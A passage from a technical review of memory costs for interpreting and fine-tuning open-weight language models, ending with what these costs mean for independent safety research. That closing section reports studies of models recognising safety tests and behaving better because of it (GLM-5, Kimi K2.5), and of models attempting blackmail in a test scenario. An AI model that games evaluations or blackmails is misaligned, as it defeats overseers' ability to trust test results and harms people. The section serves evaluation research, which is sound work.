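| Crosscoder for two models, one layer | 2.1 billion | 4.3 GB | 26 GB |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer, a million features | 17 billion | 34 GB | 206 GB |
| Full lenses, 482 places | 32 billion | 65 GB | 388 GB |
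| Sparse autoencoders or transcoders, all layers | 86 billion | 172 GB | 1.0 TB |
| Natural language autoencoder | 117 billion | 234 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 TB | 21 TB |

### Published dictionaries

Most researchers can avoid the requirements in the last column by using extra models that others have already trained. Gemma Scope 2 is the largest collection. Google DeepMind's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer, and transcoders for every layer, for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 in sizes up to 27B. A dictionary of 262,144 features for one layer of the 27B model has 2.8 billion parameters and takes 5.6 GB in 16 bits, about a tenth of the model's own memory.

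Published dictionaries also support work that needs no accelerator for the model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 features from a dictionary that the research group EleutherAI trained on SmolLM2, a very small model. A commercial language model wrote a short description of each feature, and after that the mapping tool needed only the descriptions and some example texts. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts natural language autoencoders that anyone can use in a browser and links to code for training new ones.

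Researchers can use these resources only with models that someone has already covered. Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, but its cross-layer transcoders cover only those with up to 1 billion. A published dictionary may also work poorly on a compressed copy of its model, since coarse 4-bit quantisation destroyed most features in Gemma-2-2B.

Balasubramanian and Feizi question whether this training is necessary. They stored 26 million activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, along with the surrounding text, and gave a language model tools to search them. To interpret a new activation, the model looks up similar ones, proposes a concept that their texts share, removes the concept's direction from the activation and searches again. The stored activations take up 186 GB at 16 bits per value, all of which can stay outside accelerator memory. In their tests, this method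 covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of a text's main content as a published sparse autoencoder or activation oracle did.

The comparison somewhat favours their method. Their first database contained few legal texts and did poorly on summaries of bills before the US Congress, so they added legal documents before the final test. They made no similar adjustment to the trained methods, although being able to add data without retraining is also a real advantage of keeping the activations themselves.

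## How much memory does it take to change the weights?

Fine-tuning changes a model by continuing its training on new examples, such as translations or database queries, whereas dictionaries, lenses and explainer models leave the original model as it is. The usual version of fine-tuning changes every weight, and the software keeps several extra numbers in memory for each one. Most methods that use less memory do so by dropping some of those numbers.

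### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most fine-tuning uses an algorithm called Adam or a close relative of it. For a weight w with gradient g, each training step computes:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Dividing by √v makes every weight move by roughly the learning rate η per step, whether its gradients tend to be large or small. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam must store m and v between steps, so they make up its optimizer state.

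Mixed-precision training does the large multiplications in 16 bits and the updates in 32 bits:

training state = parameters × (2 + 2 + 4 + 8) bytes

The terms are the 16-bit weight, its 16-bit gradient, a 32-bit master copy of the weight, and the two 32-bit averages. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) use the same count in *SuperOffload* and point out that a 96 GB accelerator can hold the training state of only about 6 billion parameters.

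Training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights because single updates are tiny. In the usual 16-bit format, representable values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a step covers less than a tenth of that gap, so a 16-bit weight would round back to its old value. The 32-bit copy accumulates these steps until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the training state takes 1.13 TB before activations, eight times as much as the 16-bit weights. This just fits on a server with eight B200s. Kimi K2, which has slightly more than a trillion parameters, needs 16.6 TB, which would fill 14 such servers. That is 28 times the size of Kimi K2.6 as released. Using only a few experts per token saves no memory during training, just as it saves none when the model only runs.

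Some programs store less. *LLMem* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that writes each gradient over the 16-bit weight it belongs to and later restores the weight from the master copy, which reduces the total to 14 bytes per weight. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the master copy and uses 12 bytes. *ApiQ* (Liao, Herold and colleagues, 2024) reports 12.6 GB of weights and 26.4 GB of optimizer state for Llama-2-7B, or only 2 bytes for each running average. Published figures for "full fine-tuning" of the same model can therefore differ by a factor of two.

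### Why the NAIRR rule gives 40 GB per billion

NAIRR tells applicants to plan for 40 GB per billion parameters, which is 2.8 TB for Llama 3.1 70B. This is two and a half times the training state, meaning the weights, gradients, master copy and optimizer state, for which NAIRR counts the same 16 GB per billion. The other 20 to 24 GB is for activations, even with checkpointing.

Estimating activation memory as a fixed amount per parameter implies a particular batch size. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate is at least 1.4 TB. With checkpointing, the saved layer inputs take 1.3 MB per token, so 1.4 TB would hold the inputs for more than a million tokens at once. A researcher can instead process one text of 2,048 tokens at a time, which takes about 3 GB for the saved inputs, and add up the gradients over many texts before updating the weights. The rule gives a safe upper limit for a grant application,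 but it can make a feasible project seem to need too much memory.

Leaving out activations altogether causes the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too low. Thomas (2024), in *Messing around with fine-tuning LLMs, part 5*, used a helper function from the training library DeepSpeed to plan the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on eight GPUs. The function's estimate was 17.7 GB per GPU for weights, gradients and optimizer state, but he needed more than 40 GB. For a model with half a billion parameters, the estimate was 8.4 GB and the actual use was about 20 GB.

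Kim and colleagues also count the output scores, which most rules omit, and allow memory for about three arrays of them. For Llama 3.1 70B and 2,048 tokens, this adds 3 GB. Their predictions of peak memory on a single GPU were within 1.6% of the measured value, whereas an older estimator was off by 42.6% on average.

### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

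W′ = W + (α/r) × A Bᵀ

If W has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, A is d₁ by r and B is d₂ by r, where the rank r is small, such as 16. The scale α is fixed. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

One adapter has r × (d₁ + d₂) parameters. With rank 16 on all seven matrices in a layer, Llama 3.1 70B has 2.6 million trainable parameters per layer and 0.2 billion in total, or 0.3% of the model. At 16 bytes each, these parameters take 3.3 GB. The frozen weights need no gradients, master copies or optimizer state, which saves nearly a terabyte.

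The backward pass still runs through the whole model, so the activations still take up memory. With 3 GB for them and 3 GB for output scores, the total is about 151 GB for one text of 2,048 tokens, which just fits on a single B200. After training, the researcher can add A Bᵀ to W, and the adapted model then takes no more memory than the original.

The loss in quality from using adapters depends on the task. *HiFT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares published results for Llama 2. At writing SQL queries, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.6% after full fine-tuning and 85.9% with adapters. On school mathematics problems, it scored 30.0% after full fine-tuning and 22.9% with adapters, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% and 35.9%. In the paper's own tests on OPT-13B, which used only 1,000 training examples per task, adapters beat full fine-tuning on seven of eleven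 tasks. Adapters seem to do well when the model only has to learn a format or has little training data, and less well when it has to become better at something difficult.

### Adapters on quantised weights

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up almost all of the memory. Since they don't change during training, they can be stored in 4 bits. Combining LoRA with 4-bit weights is called QLoRA. For Llama 3.1 70B, QLoRA takes about 53 GB, including 43 GB for the weights, so it fits on one 80 GB accelerator. Adapting the model this way takes much less memory than running it in 16 bits.

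Liao and colleagues found the same pattern at a smaller scale. On Llama-2-7B with rank-64 adapters, the memory used by weights and optimizer state fell from 39 GB to 10 GB.

The drawback is that training starts from a slightly damaged model, and the damage builds up through the layers. Take two consecutive matrices W₀ and W₁, with rounding errors δ₀ and δ₁ and input X. Ignoring the non-linear step between them, the error after the second is

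X W₀ δ₁ + X δ₀ W₁ − X δ₀ δ₁

so the second layer adds its own error to one it has inherited from the first. Liao and colleagues reduce this by choosing the 4-bit weights and the initial adapters together, one layer after another, so that each layer's output matches the original model's.

At 4 bits, the remedy made no useful difference. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower scores are better, a model fine-tuned with ordinary QLoRA scored 5.24, and one fine-tuned with the remedy scored 5.28. At 2 bits, ordinary QLoRA failed on this test, while the remedy scored 7.46. Four bits is therefore a reasonable default for adapters, and going lower requires more care.

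### Updating one layer at a time

Full fine-tuning can also save memory by changing only part of the model at each step. Liu and colleagues divide the layers into groups and update one group at a time, keeping the others frozen. At each step, the active group's optimizer state moves into accelerator memory while the rest stays in the host's memory. All the weights eventually change, so the method isn't restricted to low-rank changes.

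In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer has 856 million parameters, and its gradients, master copies and optimizer state take 12 GB. The largest group of parameters is one of the token tables, for which the same data takes 15 GB. The accelerators then need about 163 GB in total, and the host needs 0.85 TB for the data waiting to be used.

Liu and colleagues measured several methods on Llama-2-7B with an 80 GB A100, processing eight texts of 512 tokens at once.

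| Method | Peak memory |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | more than 80 GB |
| Low-rank adapters, rank 8 | 43.2 GB |
| One group of layers at a time | 40.1 GB |
| Forward passes only | about 30 GB |

On the mathematics problems, updating one group at a time scored 29.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 48.0% with the larger one, about the same as full fine-tuning. The order of updating the groups made almost no difference in a test on a small model.

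It also completed 2.3 steps per second, compared with 1.3 for adapters, partly because the backward pass can stop at the lowest unfrozen layer. This comparison favours the method because each step updates only one group of weights, so a 32-layer model needs more than 30 steps to change every weight once.

An older method, LOMO, keeps no optimizer state and updates each weight as soon as its gradient is ready. It ran out of memory in the same test. Without running averages, it also lacks Adam's ability to adjust the step size for each weight.

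### Training with forward passes only

MeZO, which Sadhika Malladi and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the backward pass. It nudges all the weights in a random direction z, measures the loss, nudges them the same distance in the opposite direction, and measures the loss again:

s = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

w ← w − η s z

The number s is the slope of the loss along z. If the loss falls in that direction, the weights move that way, and otherwise they move the opposite way. z has as many entries as the model has weights, but the software stores only the seed of the random number generator and regenerates z whenever it needs it. Memory use is therefore the same as for running the model, about 143 GB for Llama 3.1 70B.

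The 30 GB in the table is more than twice the size of a 7-billion-parameter model in 16 bits. The software probably kept the weights in 32 bits, which would take 27 GB.

This saving comes with lower accuracy and longer training. On OPT-13B, MeZO averaged 69.4 across eleven tasks and full fine-tuning averaged 72.5, according to figures Liu and colleagues took from the original study. MeZO nearly matched full fine-tuning on questions about a passage of text (84.7 against 84.9), but was far behind on judging whether one sentence follows from another in one small dataset (67.9 against 83.9). It also needs many more steps, because each step measures the slope in only one direction out of billions. MeZO can still change all the weights on hardware that can only just run the model.

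### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and training favours those that score well. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can require several models of the same size at once. These are the model being trained, a critic that predicts how well an answer will score, a fixed copy of the original model that keeps the trained one from drifting too far, and a model that assigns the scores.

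With Llama 3.1 70B in all four roles, training the policy and the critic takes 2.26 TB, and running the reward model and the reference model takes another 0.28 TB. Some algorithms need no critic, and a program can replace the reward model for scoring mathematics or code. Removing both models reduces the total from 2.54 TB to 1.27 TB.

Ouyang and colleagues avoid training the large model at all. They take a small model before and after reinforcement learning and add the difference between the two to the large model's scores for the next token:

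adjusted scores = large model + λ × (small model after − small model before)

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a pair of 14-billion-parameter models raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 68.6% to 80.7%, compared with 81.3% when the larger model was trained directly. On harder competition problems the method recovered less of the gain, reaching 18.3% against 27.6% for direct training. A pair of 8-billion-parameter models raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on school mathematics from 56.1% to 82.2%, and added 32 GB to the 141 GB of weights. The method changes the model's answers but not its weights, and it only works if someone has already trained a suitable small model.

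### Editing single facts

A formula can give the new weights needed to change one fact, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits the last matrix of one layer's feed-forward network, the one that narrows the widened vector again. It treats this matrix W as a memory in which the widened vector k at the last token of the subject's name is the key, and the output Wk is the value stored for that key.

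The method first needs the value that would produce the new fact. It finds this vector v* by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output at that one token until the model gives the desired answer. This takes activation gradients for a short prompt, at most about half a gigabyte with the weights frozen. It then solves for the matrix that returns v* for the key k* and changes the outputs for all other keys as little as possible:

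W′ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

C is the average of k kᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, so it shows which entries of the key are often active and which tend to be active together. Suppose keys had only two entries, and C were diagonal with 100 for the first and 1 for the second. To raise the output by 1 for the key (1, 1), we could add 0.5 to both weights. The formula instead adds 0.01 to the first and 0.99 to the second, because the second entry is rarely active in ordinary text. This makes the mean squared change in the output for other text about 25 times smaller than the equal split does.

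In Llama 3.1 70B, keys have 28,672 entries, so C has 28,672², or 822 million, entries and takes 3.3 GB in 32 bits. Each edited layer needs its own C, which can be reused for every later edit in that layer. Collecting the statistics requires only forward passes, but the text must contain at least 28,672 tokens for C to have an inverse, and far more for a good estimate. Including working space for solving the equation, an edit takes about 149 GB, hardly more than running the model.

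MEMIT, a later method from the same group, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The statistics for six layers take 20 GB, but the software can load them one layer at a time.

The method is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models. In Kimi K2, each expert has its own narrowing matrix and keys of 2,048 entries, so C takes only 17 MB per expert, or 6.4 GB for all the routed experts in a layer. But each expert processes only about one token in 48, so good statistics require correspondingly more text. A fact's key also passes through eight routed experts and a shared one in each layer, so the method needs a way to select which of them to change.

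Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that models edited with ROME or MEMIT, one fact after another, gradually forgot earlier edits and became worse at unrelated tasks, then broke down abruptly. One reason is that C in the formula describes ordinary text, so it doesn't specifically protect the facts that earlier edits inserted, and each new edit slightly disturbs them. The group later traced some of the sudden failures with ROME to an inconsistency in ROME's code, and a corrected version no longer collapsed in their tests. MEMIT avoids part of the problem when it inserts many facts in one batch, because it then takes the other edits into account when calculating each one.

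An edit also changes less than a person would expect. A model edited to place a company in Lyon may still name the wrong currency for its payroll. Fact editing is therefore more useful for testing where a model stores an association than for keeping the model up to date.

### Keeping the training state in host memory

Since 2025, several systems have made full fine-tuning possible on one accelerator by keeping the training state in the host's memory. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, March 2026) describes one called SlideFormer. The GPU holds only a few layers at a time. While it computes the gradients of one layer, the host's processor runs Adam on the layer just processed, and the next layer's weights are copied to the GPU. All layers share one gradient buffer, so the host needs only about 12 bytes of memory per parameter.

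The overlap works only if the GPU spends long enough computing each layer. For Qwen2.5-14B on an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB, the backward pass through one layer takes 340 milliseconds with a batch of 32 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Moving the gradients and updating the weights takes 220 milliseconds, so the GPU hardly has to wait. With only 16 texts, the update takes longer than the backward pass. The backward pass through all 48 layers takes 16 seconds with 32 texts, which suggests an overall speed of 1,000 to 1,500 tokens per second.

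Yang and Wen report that a PC with 256 GB of memory can fine-tune models of up to 24 billion parameters without losing speed, and up to 90 billion if it moves optimizer state and activations to disk. Moving both to disk reduces speed by 30 to 50%. Their main result is fine-tuning a model of more than 123 billion parameters on one RTX 4090, but they don't state how much host memory that run had. The 32-bit master copies of the weights alone would take 492 GB, nearly twice the PC's 256 GB. Even a 90-billion-parameter model would need 360 GB for them, so the largest runs must have stored the weights in some other way.

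MegaTrain, from April 2026, keeps the weights on the host in 16-bit form only and sends them to the GPU layer by layer, up to three times per training step. One buffer supplies the current layer while a second receives the next. Without this double buffering, speed fell by 31%. On an H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory, MegaTrain trained a 120-billion-parameter model, whose training state takes 1.44 TB by the formula. The table lists configurations with a known speed. Some speeds are calculated from reported operations per second, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

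| System | Model | Accelerator | Host memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlideFormer | 14 billion | RTX 4090, 24 GB | 256 GB | 1,000–1,500 |
| MegaTrain | 7 billion | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 251 GB | 768 |
| MegaTrain | 14 billion | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 251 GB | 341 |
| MegaTrain | 32 billion | A100, 80 GB | 600 GB | 590 |
| MegaTrain | 32 billion | GH200, 96 GB | 480 GB | 1,300 |

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether their shortcuts affect learning. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.99% correctly, compared with 88.93% and 88.97% when trained with two established systems. The test problems were a random part of a dataset that contains many rewordings of the same questions, so the scores overstate what the model learned. They still show that the systems train equally well.

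The measured host memory is harder to explain, because the 14-billion-parameter run on the RTX 3090 used 104 GB, or about 7 bytes per parameter, when the weights, gradients and optimizer state should take 12. The formula is safer for planning. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) gives the same formula and the same result for 120 billion parameters, but three of the four people who wrote MegaTrain also wrote this paper, so it doesn't confirm the result independently.

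Llama 3.1 70B needs 0.85 TB of host memory by the 12-byte formula. If an H200 sustains 250 trillion operations per second, as the GH200 did with the 32-billion-parameter model, it processes about 590 tokens per second. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens of translations would then take just under five hours. The link in MegaTrain's test machine carries about 26 GB per second, so each transfer of the weights takes 5.4 seconds. A batch therefore has to contain around 10,000 tokens before computation takes longer than copying.

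A faster link allows smaller batches. Lian and colleagues designed SuperOffload for the GH200, which links a GPU and a processor at 900 GB per second. Earlier systems left the GPU idle for 40 to 50% of each step, partly because the processor waited for all the gradients before it started any update. SuperOffload starts updating early and checks afterwards that the update was valid. It can train models of up to 25 billion parameters on one GH200 and 50 billion on four. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 25-billion-parameter model takes 400 GB of the machine's 480 GB of host memory.

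Host memory is now the limit. *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that it fills even faster with long texts, because these systems often move the saved activations there too. One text of 131,072 tokens adds 172 GB for Llama 3.1 70B. Kimi K2's training state takes 12.5 TB without master copies, but the H200 servers that Yuan and colleagues describe have 2 to 4 TB of host memory. The accelerator would have enough memory, since one layer takes about 34 GB in 16 bits and an H200 has room for two.

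### Models released only in low precision

Kimi K2.6 raises a further difficulty because its experts are available only in 4 bits, and nobody can usefully fine-tune 4-bit weights directly. Suppose the largest weight in a group of 32 is 0.045. The possible values in that group are then about 0.006 apart, so a weight would need about 300 Adam steps of 0.00001 in the same direction before it rounded to a different value.

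The researcher can expand the weights to 16 bits and fine-tune them, but that takes the full 16.6 TB of training state, and compressing the result again may erase the changes. The expanded weights start exactly on the 4-bit values they came from, so if the scale factors stay the same, any change smaller than half the gap to the next 4-bit value is rounded away. This affects a model first trained in 16 bits less, because some of its weights lie close enough to a rounding boundary for a small change to move them across it.

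Training can prepare a model for 4-bit rounding by rounding the weights in every forward pass while applying the updates to a 32-bit master copy. This produces a good 4-bit model but doesn't reduce the memory needed for training.

Adapters avoid the problem as long as they stay separate from the weights. Liao and colleagues' method for correcting rounding errors needs the full-precision original, which Moonshot AI has not released. However, the 4-bit model is treated as the original here, so there is no initial error to correct. Rank-16 adapters on Kimi's attention matrices and shared experts have roughly 0.1 billion parameters and need less than 2 GB for training. Adapters on every routed expert have 10 billion parameters and need 163 GB, more than a quarter of the released model's size. The software also has to run the backward pass through 4-bit weights, which the Inkling lens's developer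 did by expanding them piece by piece.

Fact edits can also stay separate from the quantised weights. A ROME edit changes all 235 million entries of a matrix in Llama 3.1 70B by tiny amounts, and 4-bit rounding would erase most of these changes. But the edit is the product of two vectors, which take 74 KB in 16 bits, and the software can apply it alongside the quantised matrix like a rank-1 adapter.

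### The methods compared

The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 70B with one text of 2,048 tokens. Running the model in 16 bits takes about 143 GB, including the cache and working space. The training rows assume checkpointing and 3 GB for output scores. The host-memory row gives the minimum for small batches.

| Method | Accelerator memory | Multiple of inference | Host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
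| Host-memory fine-tuning, no master copy | 15 GB | 0.1 | 0.85 TB |
| Rank-16 adapters on 4-bit weights | 53 GB | 0.4 | little |
| Forward passes only | 143 GB | 1.0 | little |
| Editing facts in one layer | 149 GB | 1.04 | little |
| Rank-16 adapters on 16-bit weights | 151 GB | 1.06 | little |
| One layer at a time | 163 GB | 1.1 | 0.85 TB |
| Full fine-tuning, no master copy | 0.85 TB | 6 | little |
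| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per parameter | 1.14 TB | 8 | little |
| Reinforcement learning with four models | 2.6 TB | 18 | little |

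## What do these requirements mean for independent safety research?

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can usually also read its activations, steer it and compute gradients on short prompts, because these methods need little memory beyond what the weights take. A university group or small non-profit is therefore limited mainly by whether it can load the model.

### Which models researchers have studied

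Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024, published at the ICLR conference in 2025). They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and removed surveys, tutorials, software reports, anything from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or designs other than transformers. For each remaining paper, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%.

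Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. Much more capable open-weight models were available for most of that time.

According to the same survey, the median newly released open-weight model in 2019 and 2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The ratios for the years in between include 67.7 and 4.8, so the gap has not grown steadily.

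Counting each paper by its largest model overstates how much research is done on large models, because a paper that ran only one final check on a large model counts as a study of that model. But the citations of a single review probably favour papers that introduced new methods, and people often try new methods on small models first.

The survey is also two years old, but repeating it with the same threshold would not be very informative. Several interpretability papers from 2026 use Qwen3-4B, which scores around 70% on MMLU with only four billion parameters, so a new count could show a large improvement even if nobody had moved to a bigger machine.

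### How much of the gap comes from memory

Memory explains little of the 60.6%. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in July 2023, scores about 45% on MMLU, and Mistral 7B, released that September, scores about 60%. Each model's weights take roughly 14 GB in 16 bits, so either fits on a 24 GB consumer card with room for the saved activations of a short prompt. Papers from early 2023 predate these models, but later ones could have used a model that scores above 40% without needing a data-centre GPU.

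Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering is part of the reason. A researcher who moves from one GPU to several has to make the experiment's code work with sharding, and often with quantisation too. Until recently, the interpretability libraries that most people learned on supported this badly or not at all, which is one reason the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave for building vLLM-Lens.

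Researchers probably also use GPT-2 Small out of habit. Many early results on circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, come from this model, and anyone who wants to check or extend those results needs to use it too.

Small models also allow more thorough experiments. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher can patch every pair of heads in about 10,000 runs. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so the same experiment would take 13 million runs of a much slower model. The small model is the better choice for testing whether a new attribution method agrees with direct patching, even for someone with a large cluster.

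Above about 70 billion parameters, memory becomes a more likely explanation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that working with larger models requires a leap in complexity and resources, and give the example of a 530-billion-parameter model that needs 1 TB of memory. Kimi K2.6 needs less because most of its weights are stored in 4 bits, but in practice it still requires a server with eight H200s.

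### Does the size of the model change the findings?

Outside researchers' reliance on small models would hardly matter if those models behaved like large ones. The best test case so far for whether they do is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The worry is evaluation gaming, where a model behaves better because it recognises the test, so the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

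In 2026, Read and colleagues at AISI reported evaluation gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion. They did not find the same in smaller models. In a blackmail scenario, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly a quarter of its runs, but it attempted blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others.

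This is a good reason to have access to large models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because different companies trained the models on different data with different methods.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to tell from the activations whether a prompt was a test or ordinary use. Across the 15 models, evaluation awareness followed a power law in model size:

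awareness ≈ c × Nᵏ

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and k are constants fitted to the data. On this account, evaluation awareness is present in small models and increases gradually with size. A group with one consumer graphics card could study it in small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

Extrapolating to Kimi K2 is difficult, however, because it isn't clear which parameter count to use for N. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 15 times the largest size in the study, but it uses only 32.6 billion of them for each token, which is well inside the study's range. The two choices lead to very different predictions.

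The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A probe can find a distinction in the activations that has no effect on what the model does. Read and colleagues studied what the models said and did. A gradual increase in what a probe can read might lead to a visible change in behaviour only in some large models.

Size is not the only factor. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores from Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore that counted how often models recognised a test scenario and adjusted their responses. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 scored 39%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the largest of the three at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 17%.

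Large open models also let outsiders check AI companies' methods. Anthropic has steered its Claude models to suppress evaluation awareness to see whether they then behaved worse. AISI repeated the procedure on GLM-5. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the work, reports that the team also tried vectors unrelated to testing. One came from the difference between "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top shelf".

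The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vector aimed at evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say that it was in a test and to refrain from blackmail. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model had been gaming the test, because an unrelated vector can change behaviour about as much.

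AISI needed GLM-5 to study a model that games evaluations. But the problem with unrelated vectors might show up in any model that sometimes attempts blackmail, including ones that fit on a single GPU. A positive finding in a small model, such as a flaw in a method, is often enough to justify caution about large ones, but a negative finding is much less useful because the behaviour may not occur at that size.

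### What three projects would cost to rent

A researcher without suitable hardware can rent it by the hour:

cost = number of accelerators × hours × price per accelerator-hour

The memory a job needs determines the minimum number of accelerators, and the amount of computation determines the number of accelerator-hours. Accelerator-hours stay roughly the same if more accelerators share the work efficiently. A job that needs a lot of memory can therefore be cheap if it doesn't take long.

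The table compares three projects. Rental prices vary between providers and from month to month, so the costs in it are based on a round figure of $4 per GPU-hour for every type of GPU. All the costs would halve at $2 and double at $8.

| Project | Machine | GPU-hours of computation | Cost of computation | Cost of a week's rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 probe evaluations on Kimi K2.5 | 16 H100s | 118 | $470 | $10,800 |
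| Dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B | 4 H100s | 103 | $410 | $2,700 |
| Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 70B | 8 B200s | 12 | $50 | $5,400 |

The probing figure comes from the vLLM-Lens timing for Kimi K2.5, where one evaluation of three lie-detection probes used 1.2 GPU-hours, or about $5.

The dictionary has 65,536 features and is trained on a billion tokens. Running Llama 3.1 70B takes about two operations per parameter per token, so collecting the activations takes 98 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second. Training the dictionary takes six operations per parameter per token, but it has only 1.07 billion parameters, so this adds less than five GPU-hours. Saving the activations takes 16 TB of disk space, which may be harder for a small group to get than the GPUs.

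Full fine-tuning needs the most memory of the three, 1.14 TB, but the least computation. The computation estimate assumes three passes through ten million tokens with gradient checkpointing, which takes eight operations per parameter per token. Eight accelerators would finish in about an hour and a half. One H200 would take about 15 hours, for $60, if the training state were kept in host memory. Renting eight accelerators costs nearly the same, so a researcher who rents has little reason to choose the slower method, but it may be the only option for one who owns a single H200.

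In each case, renting the machine for a week costs much more than the computation alone would. Researchers spend most of a project writing code, fixing errors and thinking about results, and a rented machine costs the same whether or not it is in use. They can shut it down between sessions, but then they have to reload the model, and the provider may have no free machine when demand is high. Researchers can save most of the money by developing the experiment on a small model and renting the large machine only for the final runs.

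A few projects are still too large for independent researchers. A cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.1 70B with 65,536 features per layer would have 87 times as many parameters as the one Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B. With the same number of tokens and the same efficiency, training it would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, cost about $49,000, and require at least 270 H100s at once. Few providers rent that many GPUs to a first-time customer for two days.

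### One loaded model for many researchers

Researchers can avoid paying for idle machines by sharing a loaded model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, keeps a selection of open-weight models running on a cluster. Researchers use NNsight, a library that extends PyTorch, to send experiments to NDIF.

The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. NNsight records each operation in a graph instead of running it immediately, and also records where the graph reads a value from the model or writes one back. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which runs the model, carries out the recorded operations at the right moments, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

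In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the". Their code sets three entries of the widened feed-forward vector in one layer to 10 at the last token, and the model continues with "lie". The researcher sends a few lines of instructions and gets back the scores for the next token, while the 16 GB of weights stay on the cluster.

An experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same forward pass, because the late value doesn't exist yet. That takes two passes, which the researcher can send as one request. The server also supports gradients. It frees each intermediate value as soon as no remaining operation needs it, which reduces the memory that complicated experiments use.

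Researchers can share one copy of a model only if their experiments can't interfere with each other. NDIF allows only a fixed list of operations and gives nobody direct access to the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic that lets researchers run any code on a model. Since arbitrary code could interfere with other people's work, each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. Giving ten people their own copies of Kimi K2.6 would take about 6 TB of memory, while one shared copy takes 0.6 TB.

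In the version the paper describes, NDIF runs the experiments on a model one after another. The machine therefore needs spare memory for only one experiment at a time, but a long job delays everyone behind it. The developers planned to combine several users' experiments in one batch later, which would shorten the queue but require more memory.

Users can't change the shared weights, but they can imitate small changes. Suppose a researcher wants to add the product of two vectors, u and v, to a weight matrix W. For any input x,

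(W + u vᵀ)x = Wx + u (vᵀx)

so it is enough to add the second term to the layer's output. ROME edits and low-rank adapters can both work this way. Full fine-tuning can't, because it changes every weight separately, so each user would need a separate copy of the model.

When a very large model runs on several accelerators, NDIF assembles the complete activation from its slices, applies the experiment, and slices the result again. For 8,192 tokens, the widened feed-forward vectors of one layer in Llama 3.1 70B take 59 MB on each of eight accelerators when sliced, and 470 MB when complete.

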